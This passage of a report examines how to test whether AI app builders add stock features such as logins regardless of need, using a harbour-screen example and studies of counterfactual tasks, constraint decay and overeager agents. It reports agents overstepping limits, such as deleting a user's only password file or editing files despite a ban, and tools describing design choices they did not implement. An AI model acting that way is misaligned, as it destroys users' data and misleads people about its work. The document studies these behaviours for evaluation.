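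The main limitation for the harbour office's problem is that the prompts asked for the feature. Someone who types "add user authentication" wants a login, so the studies show how the agent builds a login, not whether it would add one unasked. The closest example involves feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on and off. Given the prompt "add feature flags", Opus 4.6 planned a short configuration system. Fable 5 also added controls that limit features to customers on certain payment plans, to match a list of those plans already in the project. A reviewer could consider those controls either a sensible use of context or an unrequested feature.

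Amplifying also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells private benchmarks to companies that want coding agents to choose their products, and in both studies it tells those companies that agents' choices matter. The counts may still be accurate, and Amplifying says anyone can recalculate the Fable 5 figures from its raw result files. In the February study, however, Claude Code identified the choice in each of its own responses, which could bias the counts.

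### The missing measurement

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have counted how often AI systems include logins, record-editing forms or dashboards in response to requests that need them and requests that don't. The central claim, that AI systems supply these features whether or not the request calls for them, has therefore not been measured directly, and nobody has published a value of D for any app builder.

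Some sources describe similar patterns without counting them. *INFINITEWEB* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates websites for training AI agents, designed the way it was partly because models tend to produce repetitive tasks and similar visual styles. The reviewers in WeAreDevelopers' *We compared 5 AI app builders* noticed that Base44 had added item counts, filters and delete buttons that they had not explicitly mentioned. Deleting is a CRUD operation, so this is the expected pattern, but the reviewers considered the additions logical and counted them in the product's favour.

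Other studies have counted extras in different kinds of work. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* used AI judges to look for scope creep in changes to existing projects, but only when the change was longer than the human solution, so scope creep could be much less common among all changes.

Much of the material for a direct test already exists. *UI-Bench* (2025) uses 30 website requests that deliberately avoid logins and stored data, so that account pages would not distract from the comparison of visual design. Any logins in the resulting websites would therefore be unrequested, and counting them would give the second rate in D. Measuring the first rate would require a matching set of requests that do call for accounts.

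*WebCraftBench* could supply both. In it, 17 models each built one application for each of 369 real user requirements, for a total of 6,273 applications. The checklists don't cover surplus features, but reviewers could label each requirement by whether it needs a login, then check which applications have one.

Suppose 100 of the 369 need a login and a model's rates are 95% and 70%, as in the harbour example. The estimate of D for that model would then be accurate to within about 0.07. Each model built only one application per requirement, so the analysis would not need to adjust for repeated runs. But the models worked inside Codex or Claude Code, so the result would not carry over to app builders that start from a project with a login already in it.

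## Testing with requests that contradict the usual pattern

The score D depends on reviewers agreeing about which requests need a login. They are less likely to disagree about a request that contradicts the usual pattern, because the request explicitly states the difference.

### Why ordinary requests reveal little

When a members' club asks for private pages, a system that follows the request adds a login, and so does a system that adds one to everything. We therefore can't tell from the club's program which kind of system wrote it. If a harbour office writes "No accounts and no login" in its request, only the second system should add a login.

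An unwanted login is stronger evidence of matching than a missing login is of following the request. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a matching system adds a login to 70% of its programs whatever the request, while a system that follows the request adds one to only 2% of programs when told not to. The matching system is then 35 times as likely to produce a harbour screen with a login (0.70 / 0.02). The following system is only about 3.3 times as likely to produce one without a login (0.98 / 0.30), because the matching system leaves the login out of 30% of its programs anyway.

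One failure is therefore more informative than one success, but repeated successes can still be strong evidence. If the runs are independent, five screens in a row without a login favour a system that follows the request over one that matches a template by about 370 to 1.

Real systems usually follow some contrary instructions and ignore others. The same model may obey a ban on logins but ignore a request for an unusual time of day, so each contrary request should target one behaviour.

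### Two changes to the harbour request

The harbour office tries two contrary requests on the bare model, running each 20 times. The first adds "No accounts and no login" to the original request. The second alters only the third requirement, so that the screen changes to the next day at 06:00 instead of midnight, because local crews count the small hours as part of the night before. These are the invented results:

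| Change to the request | Original request | Contrary request | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "No accounts and no login" | Login in 14 of 20 | Login in 1 of 20 | Default |
| Move the change of day from midnight to 06:00 | Wrong time in 0 of 20 | Wrong time in 9 of 20 | Override |

Chance is unlikely to explain either difference. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.00004 for the logins and 0.001 for the change of day.

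The model adds a login when the request doesn't mention one and nearly always omits it when the request rules one out, so the login is mostly a default. In one of 20 runs, the model overrode the request and added a login anyway. With so few runs, the true rate of such overrides could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%.

The request gave a time for the change of day, but in nine runs the program used midnight instead. These failures are overrides, in which a stock pattern replaces what the request specified, provided the screen really did change at midnight. If it had changed at 18:00, or never, the failure would have been an ordinary mistake with no sign of a stock pattern. Testers should therefore record what the program did as well as whether it passed.

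These results apply only to the bare model. The office's complete builder starts from files that already contain a login, so the model would have to delete existing code to obey the ban. The office would need to test that separately.

Agents sometimes violate explicit prohibitions in real use. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists an incident in which a user told an agent "Do NOT modify any existing code", but the agent changed core configuration files and the system failed to start. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it does show why the result needs checking even when the request includes a prohibition.

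### Writing matched pairs

The 06:00 result would be weak evidence about template matching if 06:00 were harder to program. A matched pair is two requests that take about the same work to meet but differ in how familiar the need is.

The two versions of the harbour program need almost the same steps. The tide file already groups the times by day, so both versions only have to pick the right group. But a computer's date changes at midnight, so the 06:00 version needs one extra step, which is to subtract six hours from the clock before it looks up the date.

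The office could estimate how much the extra step matters by testing it in a setting where it is familiar. Television listings often run from one early morning to the next, so a TV guide that starts its day at 06:00 needs the same subtraction. If the guide failed in 2 of 20 runs, roughly two of the nine harbour failures would be due to the extra step and the other seven to the unusual need. The estimate is rough because a TV guide differs from a tide screen in other ways, and 20 runs of each is a small sample.

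Some changes avoid the problem. For example, listing the day's tides from latest to earliest instead of earliest to latest changes only one word of the code. The two requests should also match in length and emphasis, or the tester may measure the effect of their wording instead.

Adding the ban on logins does not create a matched pair in this sense, because it makes the request longer and reduces the work. A useful control would replace the ban with another sentence of similar length, such as "No sound and no animation". If that sentence also reduced the number of logins, the model might be treating any list of bans as a sign that the office wants something simple.

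The test has to distinguish the requested version from the usual one. A screen that changes at midnight and one that changes at 06:00 show the same times at noon, so the tester has to set the clock to a time between the two, such as 02:00. An easy way to check the tests is to run the midnight program through the ones written for 06:00. If it passes, the tests don't distinguish the two versions.

Finally, the tester can ask the model a simple question about the altered fact, such as which day's times the screen should show at 02:00 on Tuesday. If the model answers "Monday" but builds a screen that changes at midnight, it probably did not misread the request.

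### The 2023 experiments

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made this approach well known in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They took 11 kinds of task that language models did well, such as addition, chess and programming, and changed one underlying rule in each to create what they called counterfactual tasks. A model that had learned a general method should have done about as well under the new rule.

The programming test uses ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that the first item in a list has position 1 instead of 0. Real languages such as MATLAB and R also count from one.

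The researchers asked GPT-4 to write ThonPy programs for the 164 problems in HumanEval. The share of problems it solved on the first attempt fell from 87.4% in Python to 68.2% in ThonPy. But for many of the problems, an ordinary Python solution would also pass the ThonPy tests. On the 53 problems where it would not, GPT-4's score fell from 82.5% to 40.5%, more than twice the drop on the full set.

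They also gave GPT-4 finished programs and asked what they would output. With step-by-step reasoning, it was right 73.5% of the time for Python and 24.8% for ThonPy. They tested the new counting rule separately with easy questions, such as asking for the fourth letter of "qrstu". GPT-4 answered 90.9% of these correctly, so it could usually follow the rule in simple cases.

That check does not completely rule out difficulty, because small errors add up. If a program needs five such lookups and each has a 91% chance of being right, all five will be right only 62% of the time.

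The addition results are better evidence that familiarity matters. Addition works the same way in every base, but people normally use base 10. When adding two-digit numbers with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 98.2% in base 10, 74.0% in base 16, 60.2% in base 8, 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9. Bases 9 and 11 had the lowest scores even though they are closest to base 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so they probably appear more often in training data.

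Most scores on the altered tasks were better than chance, and models that did well on the ordinary version of a task tended to do well on the altered one, so Wu and colleagues did not conclude that the models merely recited. Putting 16 worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's score in base 9 to 88.4%, still below its score of 99.9% in base 10.

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) tested a smaller change to Python. Each prompt began with a line that swapped the names of two built-in functions, such as "len", which measures length, and "print", which displays a result. After the swap, the correct code for displaying the length of x is len(print(x)) instead of print(len(x)).

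The researchers took 1,000 real functions from GitHub and prepared two endings for each, one that respected the swap and one that ignored it. They then measured the probability each model assigned to each ending. Every model assigned a higher probability to the wrong ending. In two families, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3, the gap tended to be wider in larger models.

Chat models were given both versions and had to choose the correct one. Anthropic's models succeeded 10% to 18% of the time and OpenAI's less than 4%. Guessing would have succeeded about 50% of the time, so these low scores suggest that the models favoured the familiar code, much as with midnight in the harbour example.

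Difficulty is a weak explanation because the two endings were the same length and differed only in the swapped names. Memory is more plausible, since the wrong ending was the function's original code, which the models may have seen in training. The test therefore cannot separate a general habit of using "print" in the normal way from recall of a particular function.

### Tests on newer models

The models of 2023 are long out of date, so these scores are weak evidence of how large the gap is today. More recent tests suggest that the gap persists in some models, but that the best agents can work around it.

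In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave open-source coding models the complete rules of a small programming language. The models had to predict whether a program would run or stop with an error, and identify the rule responsible for any error. One version swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + meant subtraction and * meant division. Under those rules, a program that evaluates `x * 0` is dividing by zero and should stop.

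The models tended to rely on what they had learned in training, and did especially poorly when the symbols changed meaning. They also did worse on longer programs. The human-written programs had a median of 19 lines, while the longest set, which was generated by a program, had a median of 786.

Another version replaced the familiar symbols with new ones, such as a star for addition, and performance was again poor. A new symbol has no usual meaning for a model to fall back on, so those errors may be partly due to the difficulty of working from written rules. The study also asked for predictions about programs, whereas app builders write programs and can run them.

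Being able to run code makes a large difference. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes how agents coped with Brainfuck, a language notoriously hard to write. Successful agents used a familiar language to write a program that generated the Brainfuck, ran the result against tests, and corrected the generator whenever a test failed. Weaker agents kept editing the Brainfuck by hand and often submitted it after trying a single example.

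When told about the better strategy, the weaker agents generally accepted the advice but carried it out badly, for instance by writing a generator that produced incorrect code. They were willing to abandon their usual approach, so their failures were at least partly due to a lack of skill.

The successful agents also kept relying on familiar patterns, using a familiar language to meet an unfamiliar need. Wu and colleagues had worried that a similar shortcut, translating an altered task back into the ordinary one, could make a model look more adaptable than it is. The shortcut is acceptable to someone who only needs a working program. For example, an agent that set the harbour screen's clock to 02:00 and corrected what it saw would satisfy the office, even if its first draft had used midnight.

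None of this recent work repeats the ThonPy or swapped-name tests on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence on commercial models is still the study by Luo and colleagues, in which a fact that made defensive work pointless reduced that work but did not eliminate it.

### When rules accumulate

Real requests often contain several constraints. *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, May 2026) reported that coding agents do much worse as they are given more structural rules. The agents built the back end of a blogging site, the part that stores and supplies its articles, comments and user profiles. Every version had to behave the same way and was tested with the same 291 checks.

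The study had 80 tasks that started from an empty folder, spread evenly over eight web frameworks. The simplest tasks specified only the framework. Others added up to three kinds of rule:

- **Architecture:** the code must have four layers, with dependencies running in one direction.
- **Database:** the program must use PostgreSQL or SQLite.
- **Data access:** the program must use a particular object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that lets code handle database records as objects.

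The table gives the average percentage of checks passed for five of the combinations tested. OpenHands and Mini-SWE-Agent are the harnesses.

| Model and harness | Framework only | One more rule | Two more rules | Three more rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4 | 66.4 | 52.6 | 46.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4 | 70.9 | 62.9 | 53.7 |
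| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 65.8 | 63.2 | 56.7 | 52.2 |

For the eight combinations that passed more than half of the checks at the start, the pass rate fell by an average of 30 percentage points from the simplest tasks to the most constrained.

Agents probably did worse on the constrained tasks because those tasks were harder. This explanation is simpler and fits the details better than template matching, which would mean that agents do well when free to use their usual structure and badly when a rule forbids it.

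The agents usually obeyed the rules. Automatic checkers gave a program a score of zero if it broke one, but removing that penalty changed no combination's score by more than 2.7 points. Broken rules accounted for only 1% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures with Mini-SWE-Agent, while about 71% were logic errors, in which the server started but behaved incorrectly. The agents typically used the required database and made mistakes, rather than ignoring it as an agent that overrode the request would have done.

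The rules were also conventional. PostgreSQL and SQLite are among the most familiar databases, so requiring one hardly contradicts the usual pattern. It does add work, because a program could otherwise keep its data in memory. Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in one rule and found that requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points, SQLite by 14.3, and the four-layer architecture by 9.1.

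However, adding rules did not always lower scores. Requiring an ORM lowered them by only 0.6 or 1.5 points, depending on the library, too little to distinguish from zero. GPT-5.2's score rose from 27.1 to 48.0 when the ORM rule was added to the other two. The researchers suggest the rule made it clearer how the program should access its data. There were only 12 runs at each level, so some of the increase may be luck.

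Familiarity may explain some of the differences between frameworks. Agents passed 51.4% of the checks with Express and 18.5% with Hono, although programmers use the two in similar ways. In this study Hono needed an extra adapter, and the researchers suspect that this step is rare in training data. But popularity alone does not predict the scores. Agents passed only about a quarter of the checks with Django and with FastAPI, which are both widely used. Both frameworks do a lot automatically, through conventions that are not written in the code.

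The study also included 20 tasks in which agents had to restore missing features to existing projects. Only GPT-5.2 completed more than half of them. The difficulty is therefore not limited to new projects, but these tasks had no version with fewer rules for comparison.

A matched pair of requests would test the template-matching explanation more directly. One could require the usual four layers, and the other four equally simple layers in an unusual arrangement. If both requirements lowered the score by the same amount, the loss would come from having to follow any structure at all. If the unusual arrangement lowered it more, familiarity would explain the difference.

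Other rules make a task easier by removing guesswork. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 people write short Python programs with ChatGPT-4o. One group could start prompting immediately. A second group had to write down the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and assumptions before prompting. A third also had to list edge cases, rules for breaking ties, conditions that must always hold and things the program must not do.

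On average, the programs failed 21.5 of 33 hidden tests in the first group, 19.7 in the second and 11.4 in the third. Unsupported assumptions caused failures in 58% of the relevant tests in the first group and 24% in the third. One would expect this if many of the failures were bad defaults, since some hidden tests covered plausible rules that the task description had left out.

These results are compatible with Dente and colleagues' because the two sets of rules had different effects. A required database adds work without changing what the user sees, whereas a rule about which meeting slots are valid gives the model information it would otherwise have to guess. The hidden tests check for valid slots whether or not the model is given that rule.

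The study is less clear about which kind of rule helped. Lists of prohibited behaviour correlated with success exactly as strongly as lists of conditions that must always hold, probably because the same people wrote both. The third group also thought harder about the problem, so the improvement may not come from the wording alone. After adjusting for the task and correcting for multiple comparisons, the difference in failures between the first and third groups was no longer statistically significant. ChatGPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might guess more of the unstated rules correctly.

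### What the results imply about comprehension

Passing a contrary request does not prove comprehension, even in the modest sense that features change when the need changes. A system could pass "No accounts and no login" by spotting those words and deleting the login page. The office could make this harder by stating a fact instead: "The screen has no keyboard, mouse or touch input." Nobody could log in on such a screen, but the sentence does not mention accounts. If this request reduced the number of logins as much as the explicit ban did, a simple keyword rule would be an unlikely explanation.

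Failing such a test does not prove that a model doesn't understand the request either, because people also make mistakes when a familiar task changes. A programmer who moves from Python to R may keep counting from zero for a while despite understanding how to count.

Wu and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that people might do worse on altered tasks when short of time, but expect them to succeed if they can think and revise. They borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. Their expectation about people is a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that it is debatable whether their own tests gave the models enough room to reason.

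The same distinction suggests a further test for the harbour screen. The office could repeat the 06:00 request and tell the model to check its program at 02:00 before finishing. If the failures disappeared, they would look like slips. If the check showed Tuesday's times at 02:00 on Tuesday and the model accepted them as correct, it would be harder to say that it had understood the request. The first result would be better news for the office, but unchecked slips would still put the wrong times on the noticeboard.

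*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that models fail in ways that people do not. It says exams work for people because human misunderstandings are few and predictable. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A handful of well-chosen questions can therefore expose these misunderstandings. The paper calls such a set of questions a keystone.

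Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each possible example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

and no smaller set would do. The implication holds only for interpretations that people might hold. A model could have some other interpretation that gives the right answers on S and wrong answers elsewhere. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

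The researchers tested for it by first asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly, and they failed 40% of the time both when producing an example and when editing one. When recognising examples, they answered about 27% of the yes-or-no questions wrong, which the paper reports as 55% because its scale sets guessing at 100%.

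In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not. Mancoridis and colleagues believe no human would give this combination of answers.

There are good objections to this argument. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but cannot write one, so a correct definition may be a poor keystone even for people. The recognition task is fairer because spotting a sonnet takes less skill than writing one. The formal definition of a potemkin also covers any wrong answer that follows a correct definition, although a person who understands haiku can still miscount a syllable. GPT-4o recognized that its line did not rhyme, so it might have corrected the line if asked to check. All seven models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

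Even so, the argument is a useful warning for the harbour office. A human programmer who says that the screen should show Monday's times at 02:00 on Tuesday will probably build it that way. A model's correct answer is weaker evidence that its program will do the same, so the program still needs testing at 02:00.

*Design Theater* measured a similar gap in finished interfaces. The five tools it tested explained their design choices as they worked, with statements such as "I will include keyboard-navigable tabs". The researchers extracted every statement specific enough to check, and two evaluators compared each one with the finished interface. A choice scored 1 if the tool had carried it out fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all.

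The average score was 0.75, and it fell to 0.66 for tasks centred on how the interface behaves. According to the paper, this means that roughly 25% and 34% of the stated reasons were not implemented. But partial work earned half a point, so a score of 0.75 could also mean that half of the choices were only partly carried out. Claude had the highest score, 0.87, and Firebase Studio the lowest, 0.53.

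A tool can describe its work accurately and still miss what the user needs. Claude's explanations matched its interfaces better than ChatGPT's, scoring 0.87 against 0.80, but Claude followed only 54% of the design principles that the requests implied, well behind ChatGPT. The tasks about behaviour implied 16 principles, including preventing errors and letting users undo their actions. ChatGPT followed six of these, while Claude, Bolt and v0 each followed one and Firebase Studio followed none.

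The scoring also favours tools that come with little explanation, because evaluators checked only the choices described in the explanation. A harbour screen with no explanation of when the day changes would lose no points for changing it at midnight.

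## How the tests can mislead

A test can give the wrong result even with many runs and reviewers who agree. The wording of the request, the choice of tasks, the scoring and changes to the product can each make a system look more or less prone to template matching than it is.

### Prompts that give away the answer

If the harbour office added "Build only what is listed here" to its test request, fewer screens would probably have a login. But most customers never write such a line, and the test would then measure whether the builder obeys a stated limit, not whether it can work out the limit from the purpose of the request.

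In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues measured how much a line like this can matter. They looked for "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user authorised on an ordinary, harmless task. In one example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some passwords. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

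Their benchmark, OverEager-Gen, has 500 such scenarios, and the study includes about 7,500 runs on 15 combinations of harness and model. Each scenario contains traps, such as the password file, and fixed rules check afterwards whether the agent triggered any. Each scenario in a separate set of 76 had two prompts, identical except that one included a "Scope of consent" section stating what the agent was allowed to do. The table shows how often Claude Code took an out-of-scope action.

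| Model in Claude Code | With the scope statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

With GLM-4.6, removing the statement raised the count from 0 to 13 of the 76 scenarios. If the statement made no difference, each of those 13 changes would have been equally likely to go either way, so the p-value is 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.0002.

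Qu and colleagues conclude that an agent given the statement matches its actions to the text and stops inferring limits for itself. Users also want an agent to obey clear limits, so the low rates aren't false, but they don't show whether the agent can infer limits that aren't stated. Removing the statement also shortened the prompt, and the comparison didn't control for this by including a version with a neutral passage of the same length.

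The 17-point effect is also unlikely to hold for tasks in general. The researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand and treat the result as an upper limit for especially sensitive cases. In the 500 main scenarios, where the prompt style, files and traps also varied, GLM-4.6 in Claude Code went out of scope in 14.4% of runs with no statement of limits and 11.8% with an explicit one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.78). Results on the smaller set were also unstable. Without the statement, MiniMax-M2.7 went out of scope in 21.1% of runs on one version of the set and 6.6% on another.

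Testers can fix this by running the request with and without the limit and reporting both results. The harbour office has already done this with its ban on logins. The rate without the ban better reflects what an ordinary customer would get.

### Harnesses, and actions that are not features

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed this with 10,000 runs on 20 combinations of harness and model, and scored 19.5% of the runs as overeager. The rate ranged from 4.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI to 57.2% for GLM-5 in OpenHands. Both studies found that the harness mattered more than the model, but they differ on which harness is the most careful.

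| Harness | OverEager-Gen, Sonnet 4.6 | OverEager-Gen, average of three models | SNARE, Sonnet 4.6 | SNARE, average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 17.4% | 19.6% | 14.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 8.5% | 11.2% | 16.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.2% | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 1.9% | 42.8% | 36.2% |

OpenHands ranked best in the earlier test by Qu and colleagues but worst in SNARE, even with the same model. One likely reason is that SNARE also counts a run as overeager if the agent leaves files added or deleted, including changes the user would have accepted. It is also unclear why OpenHands had a low overeager rate in the earlier test. Qu and colleagues attribute it to OpenHands asking before it continues, but they had switched off its confirmation setting for the test.

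SNARE also favours the kinds of scenario that have already produced violations, and it adds pressure to the prompts, such as "ASAP, demo in 5 minutes". The paper accordingly calls 19.5% an elicitation rate, meaning how often the method can provoke the behaviour, not how often it happens in normal use. One added phrase, "Feel free to clean up anything else", arguably authorises some of the deletions that the scoring counts as violations. Such a phrase can make an agent look more reckless than it usually is, just as a scope statement can make it look more careful.

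Both benchmarks measure unrequested actions, such as deleting a file or reading a password, so they don't show how often a builder adds unrequested features, such as a login, to a finished application. The closest category they measure is scope creep, such as tidying code near the part the user asked about. In one repeat of the OverEager-Gen experiment, scope creep occurred in 9.3% of the relevant runs with Codex CLI and in none with the other three harnesses.

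### Test sets that suit the template

A builder that adds a login to everything will do well on a test set in which nearly every application needs one. Let q be the share of requests that need a login, h the rate at which the builder adds one when needed, and f the rate when not needed. Then

share of correct decisions = q × h + (1 − q) × (1 − f)

For the harbour office's bare model, h is 95% and f is 70%. If 90% of the requests need a login, the model makes the right decision 88.5% of the time. If only 10% do, it is right 36.5% of the time. Its D is 0.25 in both cases, because D does not depend on the mix of requests.

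Ordinary business software makes up only a small part of *WebCoderBench*. Of its 1,572 requests from real users, 435 are for entertainment websites and 404 for utility websites. Only 10% are for the internal systems of businesses (116) or online shops (40). The benchmark also accepts only front-end programs in plain HTML, so a login page would usually have no server to check passwords against.

The suspicion fits a second benchmark better. Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Code Bench*, wrote specifications for 100 web applications:

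- 24 are for personal use, such as a habit tracker, and mostly have no login.
- 45 are products that someone starting a business might build, often with a simple email login.
- 31 are internal business tools, often with several user roles.

A login could therefore be right for up to about three-quarters of them. The harness also includes an instruction to use Supabase, which has authentication built in, for every application, so a model building a habit tracker has a login system available whether or not the tracker needs one.

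However, business software was still difficult for the 16 models, which passed an average of 43.0% of the tests for personal applications, 29.9% for start-up products and 18.6% for internal tools. Problems with sign-up, login or user roles caused 20.4% of the test failures in applications that started. A stock pattern raises the score only if the model can make it work, which many of these models could not do.

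Vague requests can also raise scores. In *WebCoderBench*, the 78 vague requests scored about 0.06 standard deviations above the average, while the clear ones were almost exactly average. *WebCoderBench* attributes this to vague requests containing fewer details for a program to get wrong. A stock program would benefit from this more than most. Testers can guard against both problems by reporting results separately for requests that need the feature and those that don't, and for vague and detailed requests.

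### Tests that ignore additions

Most functional tests check whether expected behaviour is present. *WebCoderBench* scores a program's functions by the share of a checklist that the program passes. The checklist for a Pomodoro timer, which divides work into timed sessions, covers setting the time, starting, pausing, resetting and playing a sound at the end. A timer that does these five things scores 100, even if it also has user accounts and a dashboard.

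Other parts of the overall score can even favour additions. One metric finds the largest blank rectangle on the page, as a percentage b of the image, and gives a score of

10 × √(100 − b)

Suppose the harbour screen uses a few large numerals and is 51% blank. It scores 70. If the builder adds unrequested charts that reduce the blank area to 19%, the score rises to 90. But a different metric deducts points for unused code, so an addition could lose points if it brings in code the page never runs. The overall score combines 24 metrics, and the net effect of an extra feature is hard to predict.

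To avoid testing for features that a builder would have had to guess, Tran and colleagues had two product managers check that everything in the tests was in the specification or clearly followed from it. An AI agent works through each test in a browser, and the application passes if at least 90% of the steps succeed. An unrequested login therefore matters only if it gets in the agent's way, and the application may pass if the agent can create an account and carry on.

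Some researchers do label additions. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* uses the label "overengineered" for unrequired flexibility options and groundwork for future extensions. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) labels unrequired edits to functions or files. It exempts anything the required code needs to work, such as a helper function, much as an audit accepts implied features. Both labels are assigned by comparing the code with a human programmer's solution. A new application usually has no such solution to compare against, and a human might have added extras too, so an audit against the request is a better way to count additions.

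Testers can also write tests that fail when a particular extra is present. For the harbour screen, one such test would check that a visitor can open the program on a new machine and read the times without signing in. This would detect a required login but not a chart.

As with the tests for the 06:00 screen, it is worth trying such a test on known examples first, in this case one version with a login and one without. For OverEager-Gen, Qu and colleagues scripted three ways of doing each task, from cautious to overeager, and required the sets of triggered traps to nest:

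T(cautious) ⊆ T(moderate) ⊆ T(overeager)

The first and last sets also had to differ, so that every scenario could be used to distinguish a cautious agent from an overeager one. But passing this check does not make a test sound. Of the 505 candidate scenarios, only 5 were left out of the benchmark, all of them duplicates, and some of those admitted had a faulty trap. When people reviewed 50 runs, they rejected 6 of the 25 violations the rules had reported, all 6 because of that trap.

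### Judges with preferences

When a person or an AI model scores a program, their biases can affect the result. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) describes earlier research in which AI judges favoured the first answer shown, longer answers and answers they had written themselves. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) defines bias in this setting as a systematic change in the verdict caused by an irrelevant cue. A more capable judge does not remove these problems, according to research summarised in *PromptOps* (2026).

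The preference for length is the most worrying for the harbour office, because judges may also prefer programs with more features. But a judge told to score only what the user requested might mark a program down for an extra page.

The evidence about what people prefer is mixed. Developers in the study by Luo and colleagues disliked every kind of unneeded defensive work, rating it 1.10 to 1.55 points lower on a five-point scale. For *WebCoderBench*, 141 people ranked what mattered to them in a generated web application. Following the request came first, with a weight of 13.8%, and general visual quality came last, with 9.0%. But people may not choose the way they say they would. The person in the WebCraftBench case chose polish over a working program.

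Researchers often validate AI judges against people's preferences. *WebDevJudge* (2025), for example, uses pairs of web applications built from the same request, such as a book review page, and a record of which application in each pair people preferred. A judge that agreed perfectly with those people would share any bias they had toward fuller programs.

AI judges of interfaces can be too generous. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge gave a positive verdict in 43% of the cases where people gave a negative one. Adding one sentence that encouraged conservative judgements raised its agreement with people from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.48. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59, short of the 0.72 between human experts. But *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports "systematic overcorrection" when models judge whether code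 meets its requirements, which suggests that some judges are too harsh.

The choice of judge can greatly change a test's result. Tran and colleagues had three people and four models check the same 18 applications step by step. Pairs of people agreed on 88.6% to 93.6% of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the people on 86.4%, but GPT-5.2 agreed on only 36.1%. Since every verdict was a pass or a fail, reversing all of GPT-5.2's verdicts would have raised its agreement to about 64%. Yet GPT-5.2 was among the best models at building the applications. The judge also had to operate the browser, so GPT-5.2's low agreement may reflect failures at that task rather than a difference in judgment.

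Repeating the scoring is a poor test for bias in the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same applications five times, the average scores had standard errors of only 1 to 3 percentage points. That rules out large random errors, but a judge that always favours extra features would be just as consistent.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends several better checks. The tester can show each pair in both orders and call it a tie if the preference flips, or ask which answer better meets named criteria instead of which is better overall. The paper also suggests cutting the longer answer to 120% of the shorter one's length. This works for prose but not for code, because a program with its last third missing won't run.

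A matched pair suits software better. The harbour office could take a screen that meets all five requirements, add charts and a dark mode to a copy, and ask the judge which version better follows the request. If the judge chose the version with the additions in 15 of 20 comparisons, with the order of the two versions alternating, the p-value would be 0.04. The 20 comparisons should cover several different pairs.

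### Tasks in the training data

A model may have seen the test tasks, or even their solutions, during training, which researchers call contamination. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had published in 2024, partly because of contamination. The benchmark tests whether models can fix real problems in existing software. OpenAI compares training on the benchmark's tasks to giving students the questions and answers before an exam.

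The same statement also describes faulty tests. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen from those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a total score can look plausible even when both problems are present. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

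Contamination is a particular problem for contrary requests, which work as tests only if they are unfamiliar to the model. If the harbour request with its 06:00 change of day became a well-known test, a model could learn that one answer and still use midnight for every other unusual request. It would then pass the test while still matching templates. The ThonPy experiments have been public since 2023, so a high score on the original problems today would be weaker evidence than it was in 2023.

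Testers can change a detail that barely affects the difficulty, such as moving the start of a new day from 06:00 to 04:30. If the model handles 06:00 much better, it may be relying on memory. Testers can also write new requests after the model's release, or keep some private. Tran and colleagues hold back half of their specifications for the final test.

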